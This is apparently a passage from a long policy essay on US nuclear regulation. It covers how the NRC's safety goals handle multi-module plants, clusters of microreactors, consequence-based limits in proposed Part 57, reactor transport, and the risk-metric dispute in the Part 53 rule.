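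Other members wanted the same target for every reactor at every site. They warned that under a site target, a utility would have to choose its design to suit the largest number of modules it might ever install, even if it never installed them all. It might then prefer one large reactor with a fairly high core damage frequency. For example, a large reactor with a core damage frequency of 9×10⁻⁵ would meet a site target of 10⁻⁴, but twelve modules at 10⁻⁵ each would total 1.2×10⁻⁴ and miss it. Yet if each module holds a twelfth of the large reactor's radioactive material, the modular plant's expected release is about a ninth of the large reactor's.

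These members thought the core damage target should depend on the national number of reactors, because it existed partly to limit the chance of an accident anywhere in the country over the lifetime of its plants. They rejected a budget for each site but accepted the reasoning behind a budget for the fleet, which most supporters of a fixed target would not do.

By January 2005 the staff had settled on a compromise, which was to add up the modules' core damage frequencies without regard to power but take each module's power into account when assessing releases. Later that year, in a paper to the Commission (SECY-05-0130), they compared three ways of handling the combined risk at a site. The NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006) lists them as ignoring combined risk, adding up the risks of only the new reactors, and adding up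 the risks of all reactors, old and new. The staff recommended counting only the new reactors, whose combined risk would have to stay within the health limits.

Under this option, later buyers do not have to make up for the risk from older reactors, but only because the total leaves that risk out. The committee thought it logical to count every unit at the site, since people living nearby are exposed to the risk from all of them. It was divided again over the targets for core damage and large releases. For the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a South African design sold in packages of eight, some members wanted targets of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for the whole package, and others wanted them for each module. Powers and Sieber opposed making the health limits a minimum requirement at all. They argued that the Commission had always treated the limits as goals and that the law required only "adequate protection".

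The NRC then asked for public comment. Reyes (2007) reported in *Staff Recommendations Regarding a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision to 10 CFR Part 50* that ten organisations and individuals had commented but reached no consensus on combined risk. The staff recommended postponing the new rules until an advanced reactor developer needed them.

An industry guide, NEI 18-04, gives a partial answer. The Nuclear Energy Institute published it in 2019 as a method for deciding which accidents the designer of a non-water-cooled reactor must plan for, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The designer checks accidents one by one and also adds up the risk from all of them. The total must stay within the NRC's two health limits, which the method counts per plant-year. As Wishart, Thornsbury and Maioli (2026) point out in *Multi-Module Risk Assessments*, a "plant" can mean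 one module or several. The modules of a twelve-module plant therefore have to share the limits as in the table's last row, except for the core damage limit, which NEI 18-04 does not impose.

Developers already use the method. General Atomics, for example, follows it for a helium-cooled reactor of about 44 megawatts (Bolin and Krahn, 2024, *Fast Modular Reactor Safety Approach and Probabilistic Risk Insights*). White explains that the method's totals guided decisions about a plant's equipment and accident analysis but were not a legal condition for a licence. The method also does not settle how to judge an accident that affects several modules at once, for which Wishart and colleagues found no accepted criteria.

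### What individual risk leaves out

The most serious objection to a fixed target is that it limits the risk to each person but not the total harm. Expected deaths are the average risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. Two plants exactly at the cancer limit would both comply, even if one had 10,000 people within ten miles and caused an average of 0.02 deaths a year, while the other had a million and caused 2.

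The individual limit does put a ceiling on part of the national total. If every American lived within ten miles of one plant, and no one lived near two, the deaths allowed would come to

340 million × 2×10⁻⁶ = 680 per year

or about 0.1% of the country's cancer deaths. But this ceiling leaves out anyone more than ten miles away, although wind can carry radioactive material much further and give small doses to a great many people. It also fails if people live near more than one plant.

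Estimates of the actual risk are well below the ceiling. Wallis cited an NRC estimate of about one early death and 90 cancer deaths a year from accidents at all American plants, compared with some 100,000 accidental deaths and 500,000 cancer deaths from other causes. Of the early proposals, the Atomic Industrial Forum's limit would have allowed the fleet only about 10 of those 90 cancer deaths, while the advisory committee's 1980 goal would have allowed about 160. If the number of plants tripled and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to about 270 cancer deaths a year, even though the risk to a typical neighbour of an existing plant would stay the same.

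Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm a nuclear accident does. After a large release, the authorities move people away and keep them away, which prevents many of the cancers and so keeps the calculated risk low, but leaves towns empty and farmland abandoned. Denning and Mubayi (2017), in *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, take Fukushima as the clearest illustration. The accident contaminated land and displaced large numbers of people for a long time, and Japan lost farm and industrial production as well as much of its electricity supply. Yet they regard the health risk to any one person, even close to a plant, as effectively negligible. On their account, a plant can be well within the NRC's numerical limits and still threaten a region with enormous losses.

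They therefore compared the monetary cost of nuclear accidents with that of other events that disrupt American society, such as hurricanes. For each kind of event, they drew a curve showing how often per year the damage would exceed a given cost. The nuclear curve came from an earlier NRC risk study and from new calculations using more recent estimates of how much radioactive material would escape. They then discussed a numerical limit on societal risk that the NRC could adopt.

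A curve for hurricanes covers the whole country, so a fair comparison needs a nuclear curve for all plants together, which rises as more are built. If each plant had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident costing at least $100 billion, a hundred plants would have a combined chance of about one in 10,000 per year, and a thousand plants about one in 1,000. Hurricanes Katrina in 2005 and Harvey in 2017 each cost more than $100 billion. With these hypothetical figures, even a thousand plants would cause such losses far less often than hurricanes do. Critics could fairly reply that a country can choose how many reactors to build but not how many hurricanes it has.

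If the NRC adopted a limit of this kind, it would in effect be limiting accidents across the whole fleet, with each accident weighted by its cost. A growing fleet would eventually reach the limit, and plants would then have to become safer, smaller or more remote. A limit on the number of people an accident forces from their homes would work the same way.

The Commission has twice declined to go in this direction. In 2000, according to the NRC history, staff acknowledged that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but they advised against one because their tools for calculating contamination and doses far from a plant were too weak. They proposed a general statement about protecting the environment instead, but in 2001 the Commission declined to revise its policy. After Fukushima, staff offered to explore a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals, and most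 of the advisory committee supported this. In 2013 the Commission decided only to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits, and it stated that economic losses should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety.

Defenders of the present system have some evidence that the omission does little harm. Some committee members argued in 2005 that the NRC's rules on where plants may be built already limit the number of people exposed. When owners renew a licence, the NRC also weighs the societal cost of possible accidents against the price of preventing them, and very few of the extra safety measures it considers are worth their cost. But the committee also found that the estimated costs of accidents at many sites, though very approximate, would probably exceed a reasonable limit, such as the cost of 100 deaths a year. It said a numerical measure of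 societal risk was important and suggested that staff consider one. The siting argument is weaker for microreactors because their makers want to put them close to customers.

### Many small plants around one town

The safety goals also assume that plants stand well apart. When the goals were written, and when engineers debated modular plants in 2005, nobody had to consider dozens of separately licensed microreactors, with different owners, around one town.

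Imagine a cluster of data centres that buys 50 microreactors of 20 megawatts each, all with their own licences. Under limits that apply to each plant, one resident within ten miles of all of them could lawfully bear an added cancer risk of

50 × 2×10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴ per year

This is 5% of an ordinary American's risk of dying of cancer, fifty times the 0.1% that the Commission chose. Someone within a mile of every unit could also face an added risk of prompt death equal to 5% of the ordinary risk of accidental death. If one company put the same 50 reactors in a single plant under NEI 18-04, both figures would be 0.1%.

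The likely risk is much lower than the permitted one. Each unit would produce about 60 megawatts of heat, or one forty-first as much as Surry. Scaling down Surry's worst accident as before, and assuming a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, the resident's added cancer risk is

50 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.004 ÷ 41) = 4.9×10⁻⁷ per year

This is a quarter of the limit for a single plant, and nearly the same as for the twelve modules above because the total heat is nearly the same. With this method, a neighbourhood reaches the limit at about 12,000 megawatts of heat, or about 4,000 megawatts of electricity, however many reactors produce it. The 20 one-megawatt reactors that Radiant has agreed to supply to Equinix would add only about 10⁻⁸ per year even if all were on one campus.

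The scaling may understate the risk to people living near a microreactor. Surry's figure is an average over everyone within ten miles of a large plant, and most of them live several miles away. A microreactor could stand much closer to homes, so the nearest residents would bear more than the average risk. Wishart and colleagues also note that some developers plan to replace a whole module when its fuel runs out and leave the old one on the site to cool. A resident may therefore live near more radioactive cores than running reactors.

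The number of licences greatly affects the risk of an accident, as opposed to the risk of death. Fifty units, each with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, have a combined frequency of 0.005 a year, which gives the resident a 10% chance of a core damage accident nearby within 20 years. If the 50 units were a single plant and the regulator divided the core damage target among them, as NRC staff proposed in 2004, the chance would be 0.2%. Few of these accidents would hurt anyone outside the plant, but the town might have to evacuate.

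Keeping a neighbour's risk below a set level, as the fixed target is meant to do, therefore requires adding up the risk from all the reactors nearby, whoever owns them. The problem of the later buyer then returns, because the first few owners could use up the whole neighbourhood's allowance. One solution is to give each small plant a fixed share from the start. In 1985 the advisory committee endorsed a similar limit within a single plant, agreeing that no one accident or issue should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. If every microreactor could use at most 1% of the health limits, a hundred could share a neighbourhood and early buyers would have no advantage. The 20-megawatt units in the example would qualify on cancer risk, at about 0.5% each. The regulator would only have to guess how many reactors one area might attract, which is easier than forecasting a national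 fleet, though still difficult where data centres are multiplying.

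## The case for limiting consequences instead of frequencies

A regulator can limit how much harm a reactor's worst accident may do instead of how often the reactor may have an accident. Supporters argue that if the worst accident would hurt nobody beyond the site boundary, it hardly matters whether a country has a hundred such reactors or ten thousand. The regulator would not have to forecast the size of the fleet, and later buyers would face the same test as earlier ones.

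American research reactors already face a limit on consequences, and many of them are on university campuses in the middle of towns. The Nuclear Energy Institute compared microreactors with these research reactors in its 2024 paper on high-volume deployment. In spring 2026 the NRC proposed a licensing route, Part 57, based on the same comparison.

### Why a smaller reactor releases less

An accident can release only what the core contains. Radioactive iodine, which causes much of the early dose after an accident, decays within weeks, so the amount in a core depends on the reactor's current power. Radiant's Kaleidos produces 3 megawatts of heat and Surry's reactor produces 2,441, so Kaleidos holds about one eight-hundredth as much iodine. The difference is smaller for caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and builds up for as long as the fuel stays in the core. Kaleidos keeps its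 fuel for up to five years, while a large reactor replaces about a third of its fuel every 18 months. At the end of its fuel's life, Kaleidos would hold roughly one five-hundredth as much caesium as Surry's reactor.

Less heat also makes a release less likely. A few hours after shutdown, a core still produces about 1% of its full power, which is 24 megawatts at Surry and 30 kilowatts in Kaleidos. A small core also loses heat more easily, because heat production grows with volume but heat escapes through the surface. A core with a thousandth of the volume of another, but the same proportions and power density, has ten times as much surface for each megawatt. Many small designs can therefore cool themselves without pumps.

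Some designs add a barrier inside the fuel. In TRISO fuel, which Kaleidos uses, layers of carbon and silicon carbide coat each kernel of uranium and hold in the fission products. Other small reactors use metal, oxide or molten-salt fuel, which lacks these coatings.

The dose at the fence shrinks less than the release does, because developers want to put the fence much closer. The dose from a drifting plume is roughly inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, so moving the fence from 1 kilometre to 100 metres raises the dose there about thirtyfold. If Kaleidos and Surry released the same fraction of their iodine, a person 100 metres from Kaleidos would receive about one twenty-fifth of the dose of a person 1 kilometre from Surry, even though the release from Kaleidos would be one eight-hundredth as large.

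### The proposed Part 57

The existing licensing rules assume that reactors are large, one-off projects built on site, according to a law firm's analysis, Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). The alternative appears in the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). To use it, an applicant would have to pass two tests, neither of which contains an accident frequency:

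- In an accident severe enough to cover a broad range of others, nobody outside the site may receive more than 1 rem.
- The reactor may contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the biological harm of different kinds of radiation. Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, so the 1-rem limit equals about three years of natural exposure. The Environmental Protection Agency advises authorities to start considering evacuation at 1 rem, and recommends it when people would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem over four days. A reactor that stays below the limit should therefore not force a town to evacuate, a harm that the NRC's health limits don't cover. For the same reason, the NRC would not require an emergency planning zone, the area around a large plant where authorities prepare protective measures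 in advance.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. The applicant assumes that an accident damages the barriers around the fuel, that the remaining barriers leak at the highest permitted rate and that one safety component fails. The applicant also assumes unfavourable weather and a person who stays at the worst spot outside the site without taking shelter. The NRC describes the 1 rem figure as a reference value for judging designs, not as a dose that the public should accept.

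Applicants could choose between two ways of defining the accident. A maximum hypothetical accident is a severe release that is physically possible, however improbable. It needs little analysis, but the calculated release is large. A maximum credible accident leaves out assumptions that the applicant can show to be unrealistic or too pessimistic, which takes more work but gives a smaller release. The applicant can also meet the limit by moving the site boundary outwards. The NRC could therefore accept different site boundaries for two identical reactors.

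The reactor's power must also fall by itself as the reactor heats up, and the reactor must be able to lose its remaining heat after shutdown without active cooling. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, calls the result a "screened pathway" in *Part 57* and supports it because a reactor must pass the tests before its developer can use the simpler rules.

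Most of the remaining provisions are meant to make it cheaper to build the same reactor many times. One application could cover any number of essentially identical reactors, either at named sites or anywhere within a large region. The NRC would review the design once, and later applicants could rely on that decision. Factories could load fuel and test reactors before shipping them, with devices to prevent an accidental chain reaction, and owners could run reactors remotely. The NRC expects to license a reactor within 6 to 12 months, compared with an average of two to four years today, according to genathekernel's newsletter article *NRC Part 57*. In the fastest cases, a reactor in an approved region could start up within days of the customer choosing a site. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for 180 days.

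In its cost estimates, the NRC assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, each of whom could own many reactors. An owner would have to justify the number of reactors at any one site, but the dose limit would not become stricter as the national fleet grew.

Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to speed up licensing, set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. Part 57 was still a proposal a month before the deadline, when the NRC issued its rule on reusing government test data. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the test data rule was the first major reactor rule the NRC had completed under the order. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* reports that several developers have already said they intend to apply under Part 57.

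### How much harm many small accidents would do

Whether the number of reactors stops mattering depends partly on how very small radiation doses affect people. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. A common estimate is 5 deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, where a person-rem is one rem received by one person or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The model therefore predicts the same number of deaths from a given total dose, however it is divided among people.

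The table compares one large accident with a thousand small ones that have the same total dose. The figures are illustrative.

| | One large accident | 1,000 small accidents |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 5,000 | 10,000 in each |
| Dose to each person | 20 rem | 0.01 rem |
| Total dose | 100,000 person-rem | 100,000 person-rem |
| Cancer deaths, linear model | 50 | 50 |
| Cancer deaths if only the dose above 10 rem does harm | 25 | 0 |

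If radiation causes cancer only above a threshold dose, and that threshold is higher than 1 rem, accidents that meet the Part 57 limit cause no cancers, no matter how many occur or how large the fleet is. If the linear model is right, each additional reactor adds some expected deaths. Epidemiologists cannot easily determine which model is right, because the predicted effect of 0.01 rem is far too small to detect among cancers from other causes.

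The NRC is keeping the linear model for now. In July 2026 it proposed to stop requiring licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", but it left the dose limits based on the model unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A regulator that accepts the model has to add up the harm from small accidents.

The total still turns out to be small. On the linear model, a dose of 1 rem adds a risk of fatal cancer of 5×10⁻⁴. The NRC's health limit allows nuclear accidents to add 2×10⁻⁶ a year, so a person who received the full 1 rem every time would stay within it as long as accidents were rarer than

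2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 5×10⁻⁴ = 4×10⁻³ per year

or one in 250 years. The usual core damage target is forty times stricter.

The 1 rem limit does not cap the number of people downwind, which also matters for society as a whole. Suppose a microreactor stands in a city with 10,000 people per square mile, and an accident gives a dose of exactly 1 rem at a fence 100 metres away. If the plume spreads over a sixteenth of a circle and the dose falls with distance as before, nearly 200,000 people within ten miles receive an average of less than 0.002 rem. Together they receive about 350 person-rem, which implies 0.18 expected deaths. Counting people further away would raise both totals, perhaps severalfold.

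A fleet of 10,000 such reactors, all in cities and each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of such an accident per year, would average one accident and 0.18 deaths a year. Wallis cited an NRC estimate of about 90 cancer deaths a year for the existing American plants. If each small reactor produces 1 megawatt, the fleet would supply about a tenth as much electricity as the existing plants and cause about a fiftieth as many deaths per unit of electricity.

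The frequency of accidents still matters, though. If each reactor had such an accident once in a century, the fleet would average 100 accidents and 18 deaths a year, about twice the existing plants' rate for the same electricity. The consequence limit allows many more accidents than the usual target would, but not an unlimited number. It also leaves out some kinds of harm. The limit applies only outside the fence, so an accident could kill workers, as the one at SL-1 did, and still meet it. It covers the dose people receive during the accident, but not any later dose from contaminated ground. A hundred accidents a year would also damage public confidence, even if nobody fell ill.

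### Which accidents to leave out

An applicant who uses the maximum credible accident must decide which accidents are too unlikely to count, and this brings frequency back in. Suppose the applicant leaves out any sequence of failures expected less than once in a million reactor-years. In a single reactor, that is a reasonable definition of incredible. In a fleet of 10,000, a sequence just below the cutoff would happen about once a century, and if there were ten such sequences, one of them would happen about once a decade. A country that wanted to see an excluded accident only once in 1,000 years would have to limit the combined frequency of all of them to

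0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year

This is the fleet budget again, applied to the accidents that the analysis ignores.

The maximum hypothetical accident avoids most of this problem because it leaves nothing out for being improbable. If every reactor in a fleet met the limit this way, the argument that the number of reactors hardly matters would be much stronger. But the method still assumes that the damaged barriers leak at no more than the permitted rate and that only one safety component fails. The NRC acknowledges that planning for a single failure does not by itself ensure safety. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer the credible version, which lets them place reactors closer to customers.

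The NRC would exempt a plant from defending against sabotage if an attack could not give anyone outside more than 25 rem, the dose limit for siting large reactors. A reactor could therefore meet the 1 rem limit for accidents, qualify for this exemption, and still expose its neighbours to as much as 25 rem in an attack. On the linear model, that dose adds about a 1% risk of fatal cancer.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a small core limits the damage even from accidents the analysis missed, because a 3-megawatt reactor can't release more radioactive material than it holds. The 10-tonne cap on fuel is meant to limit damage in this way. In the past, the NRC required extra equipment and analysis for accidents beyond those that designers had planned for, and the cap would replace those requirements for small reactors.

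### Ten tonnes as a measure of hazard

The NRC chose a limit of 10 tonnes by comparing the fuel in existing and planned reactors. Large water-cooled reactors start a fuel cycle with between 71 and 154 tonnes, and a large molten-salt design has about 43 tonnes. None of the other designs has more than 9.3 tonnes, so the limit separates the small designs from the large ones.

But fuel mass is a poor guide to the danger. Fresh uranium is only weakly radioactive, and the fission products and decay heat depend on how intensively the reactor uses it. A large pressurised-water reactor produces roughly 35 megawatts of heat per tonne of fuel. At that rate, a reactor with 10 tonnes would produce 350 megawatts and pass the test, with more than a hundred times the iodine and decay heat of Kaleidos. A low-power reactor with 11 tonnes would fail, even if it held far less radioactive material.

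At public meetings in July 2025, several developers and other interested parties asked the NRC to drop the cap on fuel mass and rely on the dose limit alone. The NRC kept the cap but asked for comments on an alternative, such as a limit on how quickly the reactor would heat up if no heat could escape. That rate depends on both the decay heat and the material that absorbs it. Suppose two reactors each contain 20 tonnes of hot graphite. A few hours after shutdown, a 3-megawatt core would warm the graphite by about 3°C an hour, and a 350-megawatt core by about 370°C an hour. The first would leave days to respond to a loss of cooling and the second only a few hours, though both could meet the cap.

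The cap also applies to each reactor separately. A plant with 16 reactors, each holding 10 tonnes, would have 160 tonnes in total, more than the largest reactor in the NRC's comparison. The total matters little if accidents affect one reactor at a time, but an earthquake or fire that damaged several at once could release much more than the amount calculated for one reactor. The NRC would require owners to examine how work on one reactor might endanger another, and to set a limit on the number of reactors at each site. A cap on the whole site's radioactive material would address the risk more directly.

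### Trusting the dose calculation

Under Part 57, much of a reactor's protection would depend on one dose calculation. If the calculated dose stays below 1 rem, the NRC would no longer require an emergency planning zone. If it stays below 1 rem without any action by operators, the reactor could also have simpler rules for staff. The NRC also thinks such designs do not necessarily need a conventional containment, and it does not expect to station a full-time inspector at them. Relaxing these requirements is reasonable if the calculation is right, but an error could leave a reactor without several layers of protection at once.

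The calculated dose can be very sensitive to a single assumption. Suppose an applicant calculates a dose of 1 rem by assuming that the fuel releases 0.1% of its iodine, and most of the dose comes from iodine. If damaged fuel actually releases 10%, the dose is about 100 rem, which is around the level where radiation sickness begins if people receive the dose quickly. Since later applicants could rely on the first approval, the same mistake would be built into every unit.

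The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics of the October rule on government test data, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents worried that military and Energy Department projects might follow different risk thresholds and containment practices from civilian ones, and that outsiders would struggle to check classified data. The same concerns apply to Part 57, which would also let applicants rely on reactors that those departments had authorised and tested. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that applicants would have to meet all its requirements.

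Independent review requires experienced reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the agency also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November. Under Part 57, the committee would concentrate on the novel parts of each design.

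A dose calculation for a small reactor is probably easier to check than a full probabilistic risk assessment. Reviewers need to know how hot the fuel gets and how much it leaks, which laboratories can measure, but not how often two diesel generators will fail together. A single review that covers a thousand reactors also justifies far more effort than a review of one small reactor would. But the NRC would have to use some of the time it saves on a more thorough first review, and its target of 6 to 12 months leaves limited room for that.

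### Reactors on the road

The consequence limit depends on a fence, but a reactor on a truck has no fence, and people in the next lane may be a few metres away.

Under the existing rules, a package for highly radioactive material must survive tests that include a nine-metre drop onto a hard surface and a half-hour fire at 800°C. A complete reactor may be too heavy or awkward to pass them. Part 57 would let developers who use the reactor itself as the package use a risk argument to show instead that the shipment is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The precedent is a method the NRC endorsed in 2024 for a transportable microreactor with TRISO fuel. That method covers only road accidents, but Part 57 would let developers adapt it to normal transport.

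The number of shipments matters when a method weighs the likelihood of an accident against its consequences. If Radiant ships its Kaleidos units with fuel inside and replaces each one every five years, a fleet of 10,000 would make about 2,000 trips a year with fresh fuel and 2,000 with used fuel. Suppose a used reactor travels 1,000 miles on average, trucks have a serious crash once in a million miles, and one such crash in a thousand breaks the reactor open. Trucks carrying used reactors would have two serious crashes a year, and there would be a release once in 500 years. With 100 units, there would be a release once in 50,000 years. The same limit on the risk of each trip would therefore allow releases 100 times as often from the larger fleet.

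Routine trips add small doses too. The existing limit for a shipment is 0.01 rem an hour at two metres from the vehicle, so a driver stuck beside the truck for an hour could receive up to 0.01 rem. If each of the 4,000 trips gave the public 0.1 person-rem, the linear model would predict 0.2 deaths a year, about as many as from the fleet's reactor accidents in the city example. The NRC has asked whether transportable microreactors need different limits and how many shipments it should assume.

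Waiting before transport reduces the risk because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. After three months, more than 99.9% of it has decayed, though nearly all the caesium remains. Experience with shipping radioactive material also helps. Americans ship about three million packages of it a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes radioactive material transportation rules updates* (2026), although few contain as much as a used reactor core. The NRC proposed in July to make its package certification rules more flexible for all shippers, partly because of microreactors.

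Radiant does not yet have permission to fuel reactors at its Tennessee factory. The licence under review would cover receiving and storing fresh fuel and loading it into the blocks that go inside the reactor. Radiant would need further licences to fuel complete reactors, test them or store them before delivery.

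## The dispute over risk metrics in the NRC's Part 53 rule

Part 53 is the NRC's new licensing route for commercial reactors of any size and type. As White explains, it formally requires a measure of a plant's total risk, which the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, did not. Each applicant proposes a way of measuring its plant's risk and a value to compare the result with, and the NRC decides whether to accept them; the rule itself contains no limit. NRC staff originally wanted to put the 1986 health limits, the QHOs, into the rule.

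### How the health limits came out of the rule

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to write the rule by the end of 2027. The rule had to create an optional licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology, according to the NRC's economic analysis of an early draft. Parts 50 and 52 suit large water-cooled reactors, so developers of other kinds have to seek exemptions from requirements that make no sense for their designs, or argue about how to interpret them.

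The staff kept the existing safety standard for reactors. According to an NRC paper on the drafts, their 2020 plan for the rule followed an earlier Commission decision that reaffirmed the safety goals and the working targets below them. The draft they sent the Commission in March 2023 offered two alternative frameworks. Framework A relied on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), while Framework B stayed closer to the traditional rules and would have let some reactors use a simpler analysis. Section 53.220(b) of the draft contained the 1986 limits on the risk of prompt death and cancer death, so a plant that exceeded either could not have got a licence.

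Commissioner Annie Caputo struck out the paragraph and gave two reasons in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. First, the Commission had written in 1995 that its safety goals were "intended to be applied generically", meaning that the NRC should not test individual plants against them. Second, she thought a fixed limit on risk was incompatible with the legal duty to consider costs. American agencies generally have to weigh the cost of a requirement, but the NRC need not do so when the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the legal minimum.

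The Commission was free to change the policy behind the first objection. It could have answered the second by declaring the health limits necessary for adequate protection, but that would have been a large step.

On 4 March 2024 the Commission approved Framework A without the health limits and rejected Framework B (Safford, 2024). Instead of meeting the health limits, an applicant would propose a comprehensive risk metric, or a set of them, and explain the method and assumptions behind the calculation. To be comprehensive, the metric or set should approximate the facility's total risk from all hazards, including fires and earthquakes, and in all operating states, including shutdown. Applicants could use simplified methods for parts of the calculation if they could justify them.

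Once the NRC had approved a metric, the owner would need permission to change it, but would not have to show continuously that the plant met it. If geologists revised their estimate of how often strong earthquakes strike a site, a plant's calculated risk could double although nothing at the plant had changed, and a continuous limit might suddenly put the owner in breach of its licence. Under the Commission's instructions, the NRC would use the calculation to decide on the original licence, and later to help decide on licence amendments and some safety improvements.

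Senators from both parties praised the decision, Utility Dive reported. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute said that people following the rulemaking agreed on removing the health limits, and it called the continuous duty in the staff's draft a major legal flaw. But it expected the new approach to be less predictable for developers, because the NRC had taken many years to develop its existing stand-in targets.

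### From proposal to final rule

The NRC published the proposed rule on 30 October 2024. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) counted 152 submissions containing 915 comments. At least 44 of the submissions came from one company, Hybrid Power Technologies, and at least 27 from one individual, so the count is a poor measure of how many people held a given view.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, about three months after the comment period closed. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the order required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. This included adopting "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible risks.

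The order's most visible link to Part 53 concerns radiation doses in normal operation. It told the NRC to reconsider the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Campbell's article for the law firm K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the final rule does not use the phrase. The risk metric stayed much as the Commission had described it in 2024, without a threshold. Applicants may now use other systematic methods of evaluating risk instead of a PRA or alongside one, a change that Caputo had wanted.

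The NRC also removed a 25% threshold from the rule. The proposal would have required NRC approval for plant changes that cut certain safety margins by that much. One commenter warned that owners would then avoid claiming or building in generous margins. The NRC agreed that such a figure fit better in guidance.

The Commission affirmed the rule on 25 March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Nuclear News, 2026). The rule took effect on 29 April (*Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, official NRC notice, 2026).

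### What section 53.220 requires

Part 53 divides the events an applicant must analyse into two groups. For design-basis accidents, the applicant makes pessimistic assumptions and compares the resulting dose near the plant with a reference value of 25 rem. Section 53.220, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, covers the rest, from minor disturbances to very unlikely accidents.

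The analysis of these events must include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". They must also be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". A metric is a quantity, and its objective is the value that the plant must not exceed. For example, the metric might be the yearly risk of fatal cancer for an average person within ten miles, and the objective 2×10⁻⁶, as in the 1986 goals. The section does not specify how strict the objectives must be beyond "appropriate".

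The NRC would accept the QHOs, and applicants can also follow NEI 18-04, the industry method that applies the same limits per plant-year. The NRC has also named CDF and LERF as a possible approach for reactors that they suit. They do not suit some molten-salt designs, in which the fuel is already liquid and "core damage" has no clear meaning.

The NRC does not consider a plant "safe enough" just because it meets the objective. Its licensing decision also depends on the design-basis accidents, the site, the staffing and the layers of backup protection. The NRC has never put a number on "adequate protection", and it presumes that a plant provides such protection if it complies with all NRC regulations.

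Some applicants complained that they could not develop a metric without guidance, and the NRC promised them a guide. In August 2026 it published a notice of the draft, DG-1443, under the title *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The draft describes approaches that NRC staff would accept for developing metrics and objectives. The public had until 21 September to comment, almost five months after the rule took effect. A final guide will not be binding, because applicants may propose other ways to satisfy the rule.

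### Why the choice matters more for small reactors

For a large reactor, the NRC's best-known risk measures lead to broadly similar requirements. At Surry, the usual target for core damage frequency (CDF) is only five times stricter than the cancer limit requires, even if every accident were as bad as the worst one.

For a microreactor the measures are thousands of times apart. If the worst accident shrinks in proportion to heat output, the chance that one at Radiant's Kaleidos gives a person within ten miles a fatal cancer is about 4.9×10⁻⁶, compared with 0.004 at Surry. The core damage frequency that just meets the cancer limit is then

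2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 4.9×10⁻⁶ = 0.4 per year

So a Kaleidos could have a core damage accident every two and a half years without exceeding the cancer limit. If Radiant chose CDF as its metric, with the usual target, core damage would have to be about 4,000 times less frequent. A thousand units would have about 400 accidents a year if they only just met the cancer limit, and one every ten years if they only just met the CDF target.

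No company could sell a reactor that failed every two and a half years, and other parts of the rule would also make it hard to license one. Applicants have to set criteria for each event or category of event, and the more frequent an event is, the smaller its consequences must be. They also may not rely solely on one engineered feature or human action to handle the whole range of accidents. But applicants propose the event criteria too. If a microreactor developer chose the QHOs as its measure of total risk, that measure would hardly constrain the design, and keeping accidents rare would depend almost entirely on the event criteria and the NRC's judgement of them.

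### Whether the standard is too vague

The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were about as safe as existing ones, an aim the NRC had set itself when it proposed the rule. The NRC replied that the history of its safety goals was well documented and that the requirement was clear enough to ensure comparable safety.

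The reply does not explain how anyone would check this. When another commenter complained that the rule did not discuss how to compare the safety of different reactors, the NRC answered that its requirements "are not intended to establish reactor safety by comparison". Both answers can be right, since plants that meet an absolute standard may turn out to be as safe as the old ones. But whether they do depends on how strict the standard is, and the QHOs allow more risk than actual plants pose. A new plant could expose its neighbours to hundreds of times Surry's cancer risk and still satisfy them. The union has the stronger argument on this point.

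The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) described the metric's aim slightly differently, as showing that new plants are as safe as existing plants that meet the Commission's safety goals. If "as safe" means only that the new plants also meet those goals, the QHOs are enough, no matter how far below them the risks from existing plants are.

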